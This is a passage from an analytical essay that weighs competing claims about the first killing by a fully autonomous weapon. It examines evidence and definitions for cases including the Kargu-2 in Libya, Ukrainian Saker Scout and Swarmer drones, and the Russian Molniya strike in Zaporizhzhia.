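The panel also had poor access to people who would know what happened. It travelled to Libya in late November 2020, about half a year after the retreat. Its contact on Haftar's side had stopped answering, and Turkey gave no detailed answers about arms supplies. In its next report, the *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1973* (2022), the panel wrote that it visited eastern Libya in September 2021 for the first time since 2015, so it had written about the Kargu-2 without visiting the side the drones had supposedly attacked. The summary of the 2022 report doesn't mention autonomous weapons, but this probably means little, because there was much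 less fighting in the period it covers.

Witnesses on the ground might not have helped much. Dujardin points out that they could not have told whether a drone had a data link unless they had radio-detection equipment and knew which frequencies to check. Zak Kallenborn, who thought the drones probably had attacked autonomously, told The Verge, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." A useful source would have to be someone who operated the drones, set them up or advised those who did. The panel's "confidential military sources" might include such a person, which is the best reason to take the sentence seriously.

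### How the Kargu-2 works

The Kargu-2 is small enough for one person to carry and operate. According to Dujardin, its warhead weighs less than a kilogram, it can fly for 30 minutes, and its radio link has a range of five kilometres. The operator flies it from a tablet. In the promotional videos he watched, the software seems to recognise people and vehicles in the camera image. The operator picks one, the drone follows it, and on a further command dives on it by itself. The link stays open so that the operator can call off the attack or make the drone destroy itself. If jamming cuts the link in the last few seconds, the drone continues its dive.

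This is last-mile guidance, which Dujardin thinks was the normal way to use the drone. Dujardin also thinks the panel probably extrapolated from the manufacturer's documents.

The drone's manufacturer, STM, is a Turkish state-owned company, according to Al-Monitor. STM advertised the drone to customers as using "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" to respond to stationary or moving targets, and gave "vehicle, person etc." as examples. According to The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), STM said the drone could be used either autonomously or manually. The Independent reported that STM claimed the drone could select and attack targets by itself and work in swarms of 20.

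These quotations come from news stories published about a year after the retreat, and the company could have changed its software a lot in that time. In advertising, "autonomous" can mean that a drone searches for its own targets, or only that it completes a dive after the operator taps a truck on the screen. Dujardin says the sales documents mention both autonomous strikes and automatic detection of targets. A drone with both features could be fully autonomous if its software went from detecting to striking without waiting for a person, but having both features doesn't establish that it did.

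Dujardin's claim that the technology of the time did not allow drones to attack on their own initiative seems too strong. He compares the task to recognising faces in real time on a small computer, which was hard. But a drone does not need to recognise faces to attack whatever looks like a truck, and he accepts that drones could already recognise vehicles and people. A drone that dived on every vehicle it detected would still have been selecting targets, even though it would have made many mistakes.

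He also sees little point in flying such a drone without a link. In this retreat, though, an operator may have had some reason to use an autonomous mode, if the drone had one. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour leaves the range of the Kargu-2's radio in five minutes, and the government's own side was jamming heavily enough to neutralise Haftar's drones.

### The denials

After the story broke, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the company's technology attacked targets autonomously, the EurAsian Times reported, citing Nikkei Asia. He stressed that an operator has to press a button and can cancel at any moment before the attack.

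If pressing the button selects a particular truck, a human is in the loop. If it tells the drone to look for trucks, the drone is fully autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, and the option to cancel only puts a human on the loop. Güleryüz probably meant the first, since he was denying autonomous attacks altogether. That would match Dujardin's description of the drone, but it is hard to reconcile with STM's advertising of an autonomous mode.

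İsmail Demir, who then ran Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied the allegation in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, but he said, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." He said that Turkey never attacks a target that it cannot identify with complete certainty, and that a human controls the flight to the target. He called the Turkish armed forces' procedure for giving the final order unambiguous.

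Demir was describing Turkish policy. The panel wrote that the drones supported forces affiliated with the Libyan government, which had Turkish advisers, but it did not make clear who held the tablets. If Libyan fighters did, we can infer little from Turkish procedure about how they used the drones. Demir's admission about the technology is useful evidence of capability, though "can put" might mean only that Turkey was able to field such a drone, not that it had done so by 2020. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* also blurs the distinction between capability and use. Its headline reports that STM denied a capability, but its opening paragraph reports that the company denied anyone had used the drone that way in Libya.

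Both men had good reasons to deny the story whether or not it was true. The panel had found that Turkey repeatedly violated the embargo, and a reputation for using the first killer robots would have made its position worse. STM also sells the Kargu abroad. The company now advertises customers in 15 countries and a first European contract, with an unnamed member of both NATO and the EU. A European ministry might hesitate to buy a drone known for attacking people without human direction.

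But STM also advertises the Kargu's autonomy. STM (2025) showed a video of six Kargus detecting a mock vehicle and a group of people and automatically dividing the targets, with three drones diving on the people and three on the vehicle. After a live-fire swarm strike at a Turkish exercise in 2026, STM (2026) promoted the event as a demonstration of Turkey's "advanced capabilities in autonomous warfare technologies". This marketing doesn't show what the drone could do in 2020. It does show that STM benefits from calling the Kargu autonomous when it talks to buyers and from stressing the operator's button when it talks to critics, so neither description is strong evidence without an inspection of the software.

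The panel wanted states to respect the embargo, which gave it a reason, though not a commercial one, to stress how much the smuggled weapons mattered. It called Turkey's advanced technology "a decisive element" in Haftar's defeat. Dujardin suspects that the panel may have deliberately slanted the passage to press governments to regulate military AI. That seems unlikely, because the panel left autonomous weapons out of its summary and hardly anyone noticed the passage for more than two months.

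### How the press read it

Kallenborn brought the passage to wide attention in late May 2021 with an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and New Scientist covered it at about the same time. Many later stories were more careful than their reputation suggests. The New York Times put "may have" in its headline, and WRVO, Al-Monitor and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) all noted that the panel did not clearly report any deaths.

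Other articles dropped some of the uncertainty. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* opened by stating as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, then said the experts implied that some had probably died. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* reported that the UN described drones programmed in "autonomous mode" to attack vehicles "without further human intervention", but the panel used neither phrase in these two paragraphs.

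The most consequential change to the panel's wording appeared in *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. It quoted the panel as writing that fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged…by autonomous weapons systems". The ellipsis may only have been meant to shorten the quotation, but it replaced words including "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or". Without them, the panel appears to say outright that autonomous weapons hunted the fighters, when its full wording left open whether the unmanned combat aerial vehicles had done so instead.

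### Kallenborn and McDonald

Kallenborn and Jack McDonald hold more similar positions than the ones they are often cited for. Kallenborn is cited for the view that the drones attacked people autonomously, and McDonald for the view that nobody knows whether they did.

Kallenborn told The New York Times that the drone had clearly been used in the war, but that it was unclear whether it had chosen its own target and whether it had hurt anyone while doing so. He said the panel "heavily implies, but does not state, that it did". He was even more cautious in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), where he said he did not know whether anyone had used the weapon autonomously against people, "but we know the weapon can." He saw the only real question as whether at least one operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against humans.

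McDonald told The Verge that it was sensible to think the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was." The two men agree that the drone was probably capable of autonomous use and that nobody has proved it was used that way. They disagree about how strongly the panel's wording suggests it was.

Kallenborn has a good case about the wording. The panel wrote that the weapons "were programmed", which sounds like a description of the drones in Libya rather than of the product in general. It put that sentence directly after the one about hunting down convoys, and it would have had little reason to mention the programming there unless it thought the programming was relevant to the attacks.

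But this is only evidence of what the panel believed. The panel might have heard about the programming from an operator, or assumed that a drone with an advertised autonomous mode was using it. Elsewhere it often said how sure it was, with phrases such as "almost certain" and "highly probable". It wrote that Turkish Anka drones "probably" provided surveillance in the same offensive. It gave no such estimate for the Kargu-2, so readers can't tell whether it checked the claim or assumed it. McDonald's caution is therefore the better guide to what happened, even if Kallenborn is right about what the panel meant.

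Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations doubted that the case was important. She told The New York Times that the panel had not said how independently the drone acted, how much control people had over it or what effect it had. She said loitering munitions had already been used in several wars, and several manufacturers claimed that theirs could act autonomously. This is a fair objection to calling Libya a turning point, but it matters less to the question of which killing came first, because an unimportant attack could still have been the first.

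### Five tests for the Libyan claim

The claim is strongest on the drone's capability. STM advertised an autonomous mode, and Demir accepted that the technology existed. The main doubt is whether the version in Libya could search for and attack targets on its own, or could only finish an attack after a person had chosen the target.

The only evidence that the drones were in autonomous mode is one sentence in the panel's report. That sentence cites no specific source and describes how the drones were programmed. The Turkish denials are weak evidence against this, given the interests behind them. It is quite possible that an operator used an autonomous mode during the retreat, but the evidence doesn't show that this was likely.

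The panel reported no death from a Kargu-2. People died in the fighting around Tripoli, but nobody seems to have made public a name, a body or a video that would link any of those deaths to the drone. Kokhanovskyy's account is stronger because he at least described a particular flight and what people saw afterwards.

The cause of death would be hard to establish even with a body. The panel listed many weapons that the government's side had acquired and could have used against retreating troops.

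| Weapon | Who or what picks the target | When the panel identified the transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fırtına howitzer | Soldiers | 21 March 2020 |
| T-122 Sakarya rocket launcher | Soldiers | 18 July 2020 |
| Bayraktar TB2 drone | Remote crew | Already in use by the end of 2019 |
| Anka drone | Remote crew | 19 April 2020 |
| Harpy loitering munition | The weapon, by radar signal | 6 April 2020 |
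| Kargu-2 loitering munition | Disputed | 27 May 2020 |

Losses are difficult to match to weapons. For example, the panel attributed the Pantsirs' defeat to remotely piloted and autonomous weapons together. A Harpy could have destroyed a Pantsir that had its radar on, but would have had no signal to follow once the crew switched to cameras. A TB2 could have attacked in either case, and its missiles are much more powerful than the Kargu-2's small charge. So even if a crew died in a Pantsir, the Kargu-2 is not the most likely cause.

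An autonomous killing by a Kargu-2 in the spring of 2020 would have come at least three years before the Ukrainian test. It would also meet most of the narrower definitions, since the drone used machine learning and STM listed people among its targets, although an operator may have been able to recall the drone. But the same table includes the much older Harpy, so anyone who calls Libya the first case has to explain why the Harpy doesn't count.

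## Reports of self-targeting drones without a confirmed death

Several other developers and officials have said, or seemed to say, that drones chose their own targets in combat, but none established that such a drone had killed anyone. A Ukrainian drone called the Saker Scout may have chosen which vehicles to attack, but nobody knows who was inside them. Drone swarms in Gaza and Ukraine may have helped kill people, but a human probably chose the targets.

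| Claim | Who made it | What the machine decided | What a human decided | Where the claim fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaza swarm, 2021 | Israeli military | How to coordinate the search | What to strike | Capability |
| Saker Scout, 2023 | Its manufacturer | Which vehicle to attack | Where and when to send the drone | Death |
| Swarmer drones, 2025 | The company and a Ukrainian officer | Which drone strikes, and when | The target, or an area around it | Mode |
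| X-Drone quadcopters, 2025 | The company's founder | Possibly which soldier to attack | Whether to abort, while the link lasts | Mode |
| Crimea tests, 2026 | Ukraine's former defence minister | Which target to attack | Presumably the area and the target profile | Death |

### The Saker Scout and the crew of a tank

In October 2023, New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones were attacking targets without human help, and called this the first confirmed use of a "killer robot". The Decoder's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered autonomous attack drone* summarises the report. The drone, the Saker Scout, is a quadcopter that can carry three kilograms of explosives up to twelve kilometres, and its software can identify 64 types of military object. Soldiers can fly it by hand, use it for reconnaissance or send it to attack by itself. The manufacturer, Saker, confirmed that it was testing the autonomous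 mode on a "small scale".

The Ukrainian defence ministry had described a different use when it approved the drone a month earlier. According to Shephard Media, the Scout was to find targets and send their coordinates to accompanying attack drones. A military expert quoted in Espreso's *Saker Scout AI drone opens era of powerful changes on battlefield* also called this its main task. The attack drones were first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally steers by video, so a person would usually see the tank before hitting it. The evidence that anyone used the autonomous mode is therefore the company's own statement, not the ministry's approval.

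In that mode, the Scout targeted vehicles, not people. New Scientist wrote that the explosions were "almost certainly" killing soldiers anyway, though it had no official data. The headline of DailyAI's *Drones are killing Russian soldiers autonomously in Ukraine* (2023) left out that uncertainty. Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* described a drone that decides "who to kill", although the Scout selected only vehicles.

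A destroyed tank is poor evidence of a death. Russian tanks normally have a crew of three, but the crew may have climbed out after an earlier hit, or left the tank days before when it struck a mine. Both armies send drones against abandoned vehicles to stop the enemy from recovering and repairing them, and an abandoned tank looks much like an occupied one to recognition software. Even with the crew inside, a small charge may break a track and hurt nobody, or set off the ammunition and kill all three. Video of the burning tank often won't show whether anyone died, and a drone attacking without a link to its operator may not send any video.

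New Scientist could still have been right that somebody died. If each hit had a 20 per cent chance of killing someone, independently of the others, the chance of at least one death would be about 49 per cent after three hits (1 − 0.8³) and about 89 per cent after ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). "Small scale" could mean three hits or ten. But even if there were enough hits to make a death very likely, nobody can say when or where it happened, so nobody can tell whether it came before or after the death in a rival claim.

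If a Scout killed a tank crew in September 2023, and Kokhanovskyy's ten drones flew in mid-2024, his test was not even the first autonomous killing by a Ukrainian drone. He could still claim the first by a drone aimed at people, if his drones' target profile included them.

If Saker's description is accurate, the Scout searched an area and chose a vehicle that no person had picked, so it would count as fully autonomous regardless of who was in the vehicle. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?* called the talk of killing without a human command "somewhat spurious", because an artillery shell also kills people whom nobody individually chose. That is a fair point about the crew, whose deaths would be no more unusual than deaths from shelling, but a shell lands roughly where a gunner aimed it.

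### Israel's swarm over Gaza

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, for example to divide up a search area, avoid collisions or replace a drone with a low battery. They can do all of this while a person chooses every target.

The Israeli military used swarms of small quadcopters during its eleven-day war with Hamas in May 2021. In a later statement, quoted in ForkLog's *Israel deploys the world’s first AI-guided drone swarm in real combat*, it said this was, to its knowledge, "the first worldwide instance of using this kind of weapon". The military did not say there that the swarm selected targets without people. ForkLog adds that a human issued the commands, and StrategyPage (2021) describes a system that lets one operator control dozens of quadcopters.

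United With Israel, citing the Israeli outlet Walla, reports that each group of drones watched an assigned piece of land for rocket launchers, and that artificial intelligence helped analysts sort through large numbers of satellite and aerial images. This suggests that the software was pointing out possible launchers to people.

It is also unclear how often the quadcopters themselves carried out the strikes. Legal Insurrection's *Israel Deployed Artificial Intel-Driven Drone Swarms to Spot Terrorist Targets* (2021) quotes the Times of Israel as reporting that the military used the drones to spot rocket launches "and attack those sites", but this wording would also fit if another weapon fired. According to Daily Alert, the unit's system allowed ground forces to direct airstrikes at targets they could see. The unit found and destroyed dozens of targets in more than 30 missions, and the drones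 inspected the damage after strikes on "the targets selected for engagement". It is unclear from that phrase who selected the targets, but the involvement of the analysts, the operator and the troops calling in airstrikes suggests that people did.

People probably died in some of these strikes, but the claim to the first fully autonomous killing fails because nobody involved seems to have said that the drones could choose and attack targets alone. Even the narrower claim to the first swarm attack is uncertain. The Israeli drone expert Tal Inbar, quoted by Israel Ayer y Hoy (2021), said it was not clear that these were the first in the world.

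Later accounts made stronger claims. Defense One's *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021) called the quadcopters "a true drone swarm", which is defensible because "swarm" only implies coordination. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021) described them as "fully autonomous" drones that worked without human intervention after launch and caused "numerous militant deaths". The accounts that mention analysts and an operator contradict the claim that no human intervened, and none of them gives a death count for the swarm.

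### Ukrainian drones that decided when to strike

In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported on Ukrainian drones that used software from the company Swarmer. On a typical mission, according to The Decoder, a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position and two drones with explosives follow it. The drones' software determines which one will attack and when.

Cherevko (2025) lists the drones' decisions as the order of attacks and how to adapt when a battery runs low, but many headlines made this sound like target selection, including Cherevko's own, *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reprints what Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, told the Journal: "You set the target and the drones do the rest". On that description, a human is in the loop, because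 a person chooses the position before the two armed drones choose which of them will hit it.

In The Decoder's slightly different version, the operator marks "the area to be attacked". If that area is a single dugout, the difference doesn't matter. If it is a wood several hundred metres wide and the drones may hit anything they find there, they are fully autonomous. The typical mission is closer to the dugout case, since the reconnaissance drone was already mapping a route to a known position. The technology journalist David Hambling, interviewed in Forces News' *AI-controlled swarms tipped to be the future of drone warfare*, said a true swarm would have "just one human who's supervising", but one supervisor can still choose all the targets.

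This software is much more likely to have killed someone than the Saker Scout. According to DroneXL (2025), Ukrainian officials said the military had used it for over a year, at first to lay mines and later to strike troops, vehicles and infrastructure. One officer said his unit had used it more than a hundred times. Someone probably died in those attacks. But Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* describes the best-known example, a night mission in which three drones approached a Russian position, only as "recent" and reports no date or casualties. The more serious problem is whether the drones were fully autonomous, because even a well-documented death would probably have occurred at a position that a person had picked.

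### Fedorov and the tests in Crimea

Mykhailo Fedorov, who promoted drones as Ukraine's digital minister and then as defence minister, lost the defence post in summer 2026. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports him as saying, in a 30 July interview with The New York Times, that Ukraine had tested a drone "that autonomously chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot" in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea. Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone.

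These are Kramer's words, not a direct quotation, so relying heavily on them would be a mistake. Still, "in strikes" suggests armed drones and real Russian targets. Kramer gives no date, number of drones or result. A drone that found and destroyed an unattended radar would fit the description. Meduza (2026) wrote on 24 August that nobody had reported deaths from these attacks.

Fedorov is a better witness than most company spokesmen, because as minister he could have seen test results, and he volunteered that the weapon was not in mass production. He did have some personal stake in it, since he mentioned it among technologies he might like to work on in the private sector. His account still makes it fairly likely that a drone passed the tests of capability and mode, but the claim fails the test of death because he didn't mention one. Even if a death were found now, Crimea might not be the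 first case, because Ukraine was still testing the weapon in mid-2026 and Fedorov gave no sign that the tests began before Kokhanovskyy's.

A claim that Fedorov had confirmed autonomous kills was already circulating on a news aggregator in June, weeks before this interview. It appears to come from Kramer's mid-May New York Times profile, *Enter the killer robots*, in which nobody confirmed such a kill. Fedorov said in the profile, "Autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons", and predicted that they would protect the countries that had them through deterrence. Kramer wrote that Fedorov wanted to hand over fighting to machines, including "someday" those that could make lethal decisions, but that artificial intelligence in Ukrainian weapons was "still in its infancy". It was most useful for tasks such as helping a pilot pick out a camouflaged tank. Aides said the technology focused mostly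 on identifying equipment, not soldiers.

The aggregator may also have mixed up two people. Kokhanovskyy's story came out on 10 June, and Tom's Hardware introduced him as a "senior Ukrainian defense industry figure". Someone reading quickly, or a program summarising several articles at once, could easily have misidentified him as the defence minister. This is a guess, but it would explain why the claim appeared in June and not in May.

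Fedorov had made a stronger claim about a different weapon a year earlier. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that on 29 May 2025 he announced a battlefield-tested "mothership", a large drone that carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres. He said it could find, identify and strike targets autonomously. Its maker had announced the first autonomous missions against Russian targets three days earlier. The institute judged that it was unclear how autonomous the system really was, and its account of the trial does not identify any target that the drones hit.

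### Why a developer's word is weak evidence

Developers know their software better than anyone, but they also have to sell it. Swarmer, now a listed company, pitches itself to investors as "launching the future of autonomous warfare", according to a profile by Renaissance Capital. Its shares rose 520 per cent on their first day of trading. The promise of autonomy doesn't explain all of that rise, but a company in this market has little reason to stress how much its customers still do by hand.

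Marketing can also overstate a drone's autonomy. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes drones from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. A pamphlet for one of them, the Hornet, advertised a platform "adapting to changing conditions without human intervention". But Ukrainians told the Times that Schmidt's engineers had not programmed their weapons for full autonomy. His better-known quadcopter, the Bumblebee, needs a person to designate the target.

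Much of what companies call autonomy is last-mile guidance, in which a pilot chooses the target and the drone flies the final stretch itself. The Ukrainian firm NORDA Dynamics makes Underdog, a module that adds this guidance to other makers' drones, and had supplied more than 50,000 of them by the end of 2025. Early versions could take control 400 metres from the target, and by summer 2025 the range was 2,000 metres. At 110 kilometres an hour, that is more than a minute of flight without a pilot, which looks very autonomous from the ground. Journalists also blur the distinction between following a target and choosing one. The New York Times' *A.I. Begins Ushering In an Age of Killer Robots* opened with a drone chasing a company's chief executive on his motorcycle, but the drone had already locked onto him.

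The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, told The New York Times that its quadcopters could attack Russian soldiers with or without a human in the loop. A remote pilot could abort an attack on a target that the software had selected, but if communications failed, the drones could find and attack targets on their own. This would be full autonomy aimed at people, which even Saker did not claim. However, the founder was describing a capability, and the Times added that it was not clear whether the drones were being used this way yet. He also asked the paper not to print his name, so outsiders can't easily check what he said against his record.

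Front-line users tend to be less impressed. Euromaidan Press (2025), summarising an article by Hambling in Forbes, contrasted developers' claims of an 80 per cent hit rate with the mixed results that a National Guard drone commander saw in field tests. One manufacturer who had spent almost two years testing machine vision told an interviewer in May 2025 that it was still "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War. The cameras on small attack drones couldn't recognise targets 500 metres away. These accounts are a reason to discount claims that attacks by self-targeting drones had become routine, but they don't refute the claims about Saker or X-Drone, since a weapon that often misses can still choose a target.

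A developer's claim would be much more useful with a date, a place and a record of what the drone hit. The best-documented attacks tend to be ones in which a person chose the target. One example is a Bumblebee strike at Borysivka, near the Russian border. The crew had video until the drone lost its signal, and a second drone filmed the explosion, so The New York Times could describe the building, the pilot's switch and the moment of signal loss. Even so, nobody could tell whether the strike had hurt any Russian soldiers.

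## Wreckage of Russian drones that chose their own targets

A Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, is documented in the detail that the developers' claims lacked. On 6 July 2026, a drone resembling a model aeroplane crashed into a wall near a petrol station and exploded beside people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48.

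In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, published in The New York Times on 24 August, Kramer (2026) reported that no human had been flying the drone. His sources were drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, once it got close. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) adds that the drone hit the wall because it failed to get round an apartment building.

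### A cheap drone with an unusual computer

The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing attack drone. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that volunteers first built Molniyas in garages from foam and plywood, for about $300 each, before the Russian state paid to expand production. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025.

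Bondar's April 2026 report describes the mass-produced Molniyas as having last-mile guidance. Their software follows an object that stands out from its background but doesn't classify it, so it couldn't have searched for propane tanks. According to DroneXL, Russia didn't begin test flights of Molniyas with that ability until May 2026, so we can't tell from the model's name alone whether a particular drone chose its own target.

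We also can't tell from the choice of a petrol station whether the drone picked its own target. Local air defence officials say the autonomous tests have concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, but don't know why. But DroneXL also cites Regina Kharchenko, the city's acting mayor, who told CNN that Russian drones hit petrol stations there 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July and killed four people. Three of the four were presumably Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy. Many of the 54 hits may have come from piloted drones.

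### What each finding shows

The investigators found cameras on the drones but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Without an antenna on the drone, a pilot can't steer it by radio or mark a target for last-mile guidance. An explosion could destroy an antenna, but some of the drones that Russia tested in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact.

Ukrainian air defence officials also said the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. This in-flight observation adds to the evidence from the wreckage, and it covers both the drone that killed people and the ones that landed in good condition. Receivers can miss a signal on an unexpected frequency, but that is less likely here because the wrecks have no antennas.

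Two kinds of drone without autonomous targeting would also have no antenna and transmit nothing. A pilot steers the first kind through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds from a spool on the drone. Investigators with intact drones would almost certainly have noticed a spool, and nobody has mentioned finding one. The second kind, which is the more serious alternative, uses decades-old technology to fly by itself to coordinates entered before launch.

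Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer made by the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition on live video. They said it held stored images of the terrain, which allowed the drone to follow landmarks and stay on course. DroneXL argues that a drone flying to preset coordinates would have no use for the computer. But such a drone might well use one to navigate this way, and it could then explode at a fixed point without ever choosing a target.

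Other Russian weapons carry the Jetson computer. DroneXL lists the MS001, a version of the Shahed attack drone, and the S-71M cruise missile. Finding the computer in one of them is therefore weak evidence that the weapon chose its own targets.

The strongest finding is the drone's code, which Ukrainian officials said they could read because nobody had encrypted the computer. They said it showed which types of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone meant only to fly to fixed coordinates doesn't need such a list, and with the antenna missing as well, it is hard to see how a person could have chosen the tank during the flight.

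The targeting software may have been on the computer but not in use that day. The readable code shows only what the hardware could do, though DroneXL calls it "proof of what the hardware was doing". Kramer's phrase "most likely propane tanks" suggests that the investigators inferred the target from the list and the location. A log of what the software recognised in its last few seconds would be better evidence, but nobody has described one.

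### Who checked the findings

The investigators were all Ukrainian, and Ukraine had reasons to publicise the case, which made Russia look reckless with civilian lives and put pressure on Western companies whose chips end up in Russian weapons. However, the officials did show New York Times reporters the debris of two drones. The reporters photographed the computers inside and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed that the computers were Jetson Orins.

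Both of those wrecks came from drones other than the one that exploded near the petrol station. Meduza pointed out that the Times article doesn't show the remains of that drone. Nvidia could identify its own product from a photograph, but not the software that had run on it.

| Finding | What else could explain it | Confirmation from outside Ukraine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No antenna | Preset coordinates or a fibre-optic cable | None reported, though reporters saw two other wrecks |
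| No radio signals from the group | Preset coordinates or a fibre-optic cable | None reported |
| Jetson Orin computer | Visual navigation to preset coordinates | Nvidia, from photographs of two other drones |
| Stored terrain images | Visual navigation to preset coordinates | None reported |
| Code listing target types | Targeting software that was not in use | None reported |

The computer is the best-confirmed finding, but it is weak evidence of who chose the target. We have only Ukrainian officials' word for the code, which is the most useful evidence on that question.

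It is also a little unclear which drones the code came from. Kramer wrote that the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack" was not encrypted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the investigators read computers both from this attack and from intact test drones. A computer can survive a small explosion, so they may well have read the one from the fatal drone. If they mostly read the intact ones, they were assuming that the fatal drone carried the same software, which would be reasonable for drones of the same type that hit the same city within a few weeks.

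Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS fellow and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, told Kramer that the Nvidia computer "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. This makes sense if she meant the best proof outsiders have been able to check. The code would be better proof if Ukraine published it or let a foreign laboratory examine it. Ukraine might have kept quiet about the code so that Russia would keep leaving its computers unencrypted, but officials gave up that advantage when they told a newspaper about it.

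There is little other independent analysis. Vadym Kushnikov, who called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects", works at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute in Ukraine. The many articles that followed Kramer's added little about the drone. Gizmodo obtained a statement from Nvidia for *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, but it was about sales and export controls. Gizmodo also noted that Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the incident, and no Russian denial seems to have appeared since. Russia would have had little reason to discuss the strike whether a person or the drone chose the target.

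An earlier report makes the Ukrainian account more believable. On 3 July, three days before the deaths, the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov wrote that a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna had struck a Ukrainian facility. Beskrestnov advises Ukraine's defence minister, so he is not independent. But he wrote this before the deaths, so Ukrainian officials did not invent the antenna-less Molniya afterwards to make them more newsworthy.

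### The station, the tanks and the wall

Even if the investigators are right about everything, people can reasonably disagree about whether a fully autonomous weapon killed these three people. Humans chose the petrol station and software chose an object there as the target, but the drone hit something else and killed them.

Choosing which of a petrol station's pumps, tanks, cars and people to destroy is a bigger decision than choosing where to hit a vehicle, though the propane tank could be seen as only an aim point within the target, the station. Bondar describes a similar feature on the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition whose newer software can reportedly strike vulnerable points on a vehicle. If an operator picks the vehicle and the software picks the spot, the operator has chosen the target.

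Whether the drone counts as fully autonomous may depend on what it would have done if it had seen a propane tank behind a restaurant on the way. If it would have attacked, the station was only its search area, and the drone was fully autonomous under both the Pentagon's definition and the ICRC's. If it would have ignored every tank outside the station, the Pentagon could perhaps call it semi-autonomous, as an attack on a specific group of targets, while the ICRC would still have reason to call it autonomous. The code might show which it would have done, but the published descriptions of the code don't.

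A separate problem is that Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy died because the drone steered badly. It was not aimed at them, and as far as anyone knows its software had no instruction to attack people. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said, "Machines are making decisions to strike." That may be true of these drones, but no machine decided to strike these three people.

This doesn't necessarily disqualify the case. An autonomous weapon that misses its target and kills bystanders has still killed them, just as an artillery shell that misses a depot and lands on a house has still killed the people inside.

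But the drone may not have chosen a target yet when it crashed. Kramer writes in the opening that it hit the wall "as it tried to navigate toward a gas station", while Tom's Hardware reports that it fell short of "its chosen target". If the apartment building stood between the camera and the tanks, the software may not have seen anything to attack. In that case, a drone flying to preset coordinates could have hit the same wall and killed the same people. This possibility matters if the software must have selected a target before the death, but not if every death caused by an autonomous weapon on a mission counts.

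Under the narrower definitions, the drone meets two requirements and fails one. It had been trained to recognise its targets, and nobody could call it back because it had no antenna. But someone had sent it to attack propane tanks, so it was not a weapon aimed at people.

### Bondar's narrow "first"

Bondar told Kramer that the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of system killing civilians. Her claim covers only documented civilian deaths caused by Russian drones, so it could be true even if Kokhanovskyy's drones killed Russian soldiers in 2024 and Russian drones had been killing Ukrainian soldiers in the same way for a year.

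Some coverage broadened the claim. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, wrote that experts believed these were the "first Russian-inflicted deaths without a human in the loop". This version omits the words "documented" and "civilian", so it would be false if a Russian drone had chosen and killed even one soldier before July 2026. Another Russian drone, the V2U, may well have done so.

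### The V2U in 2025

The V2U is a loitering munition with a warhead of about three kilograms. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) puts its first known combat use in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. Its manufacturer is unknown, so the evidence comes mostly from captured drones and from what Ukrainians have seen the V2U do. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that the V2U carried a Jetson Orin computer and could search for and select targets by itself.

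At that time an operator could also fly the drone by video, through a mobile network modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider. Bondar writes that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 still had such modems, while those intercepted in October and November had no communication equipment. She concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat. The argument about the later V2Us is much like the one about the Zaporizhzhia Molniya, but an operator may have been watching the video from the earlier ones and choosing their targets.

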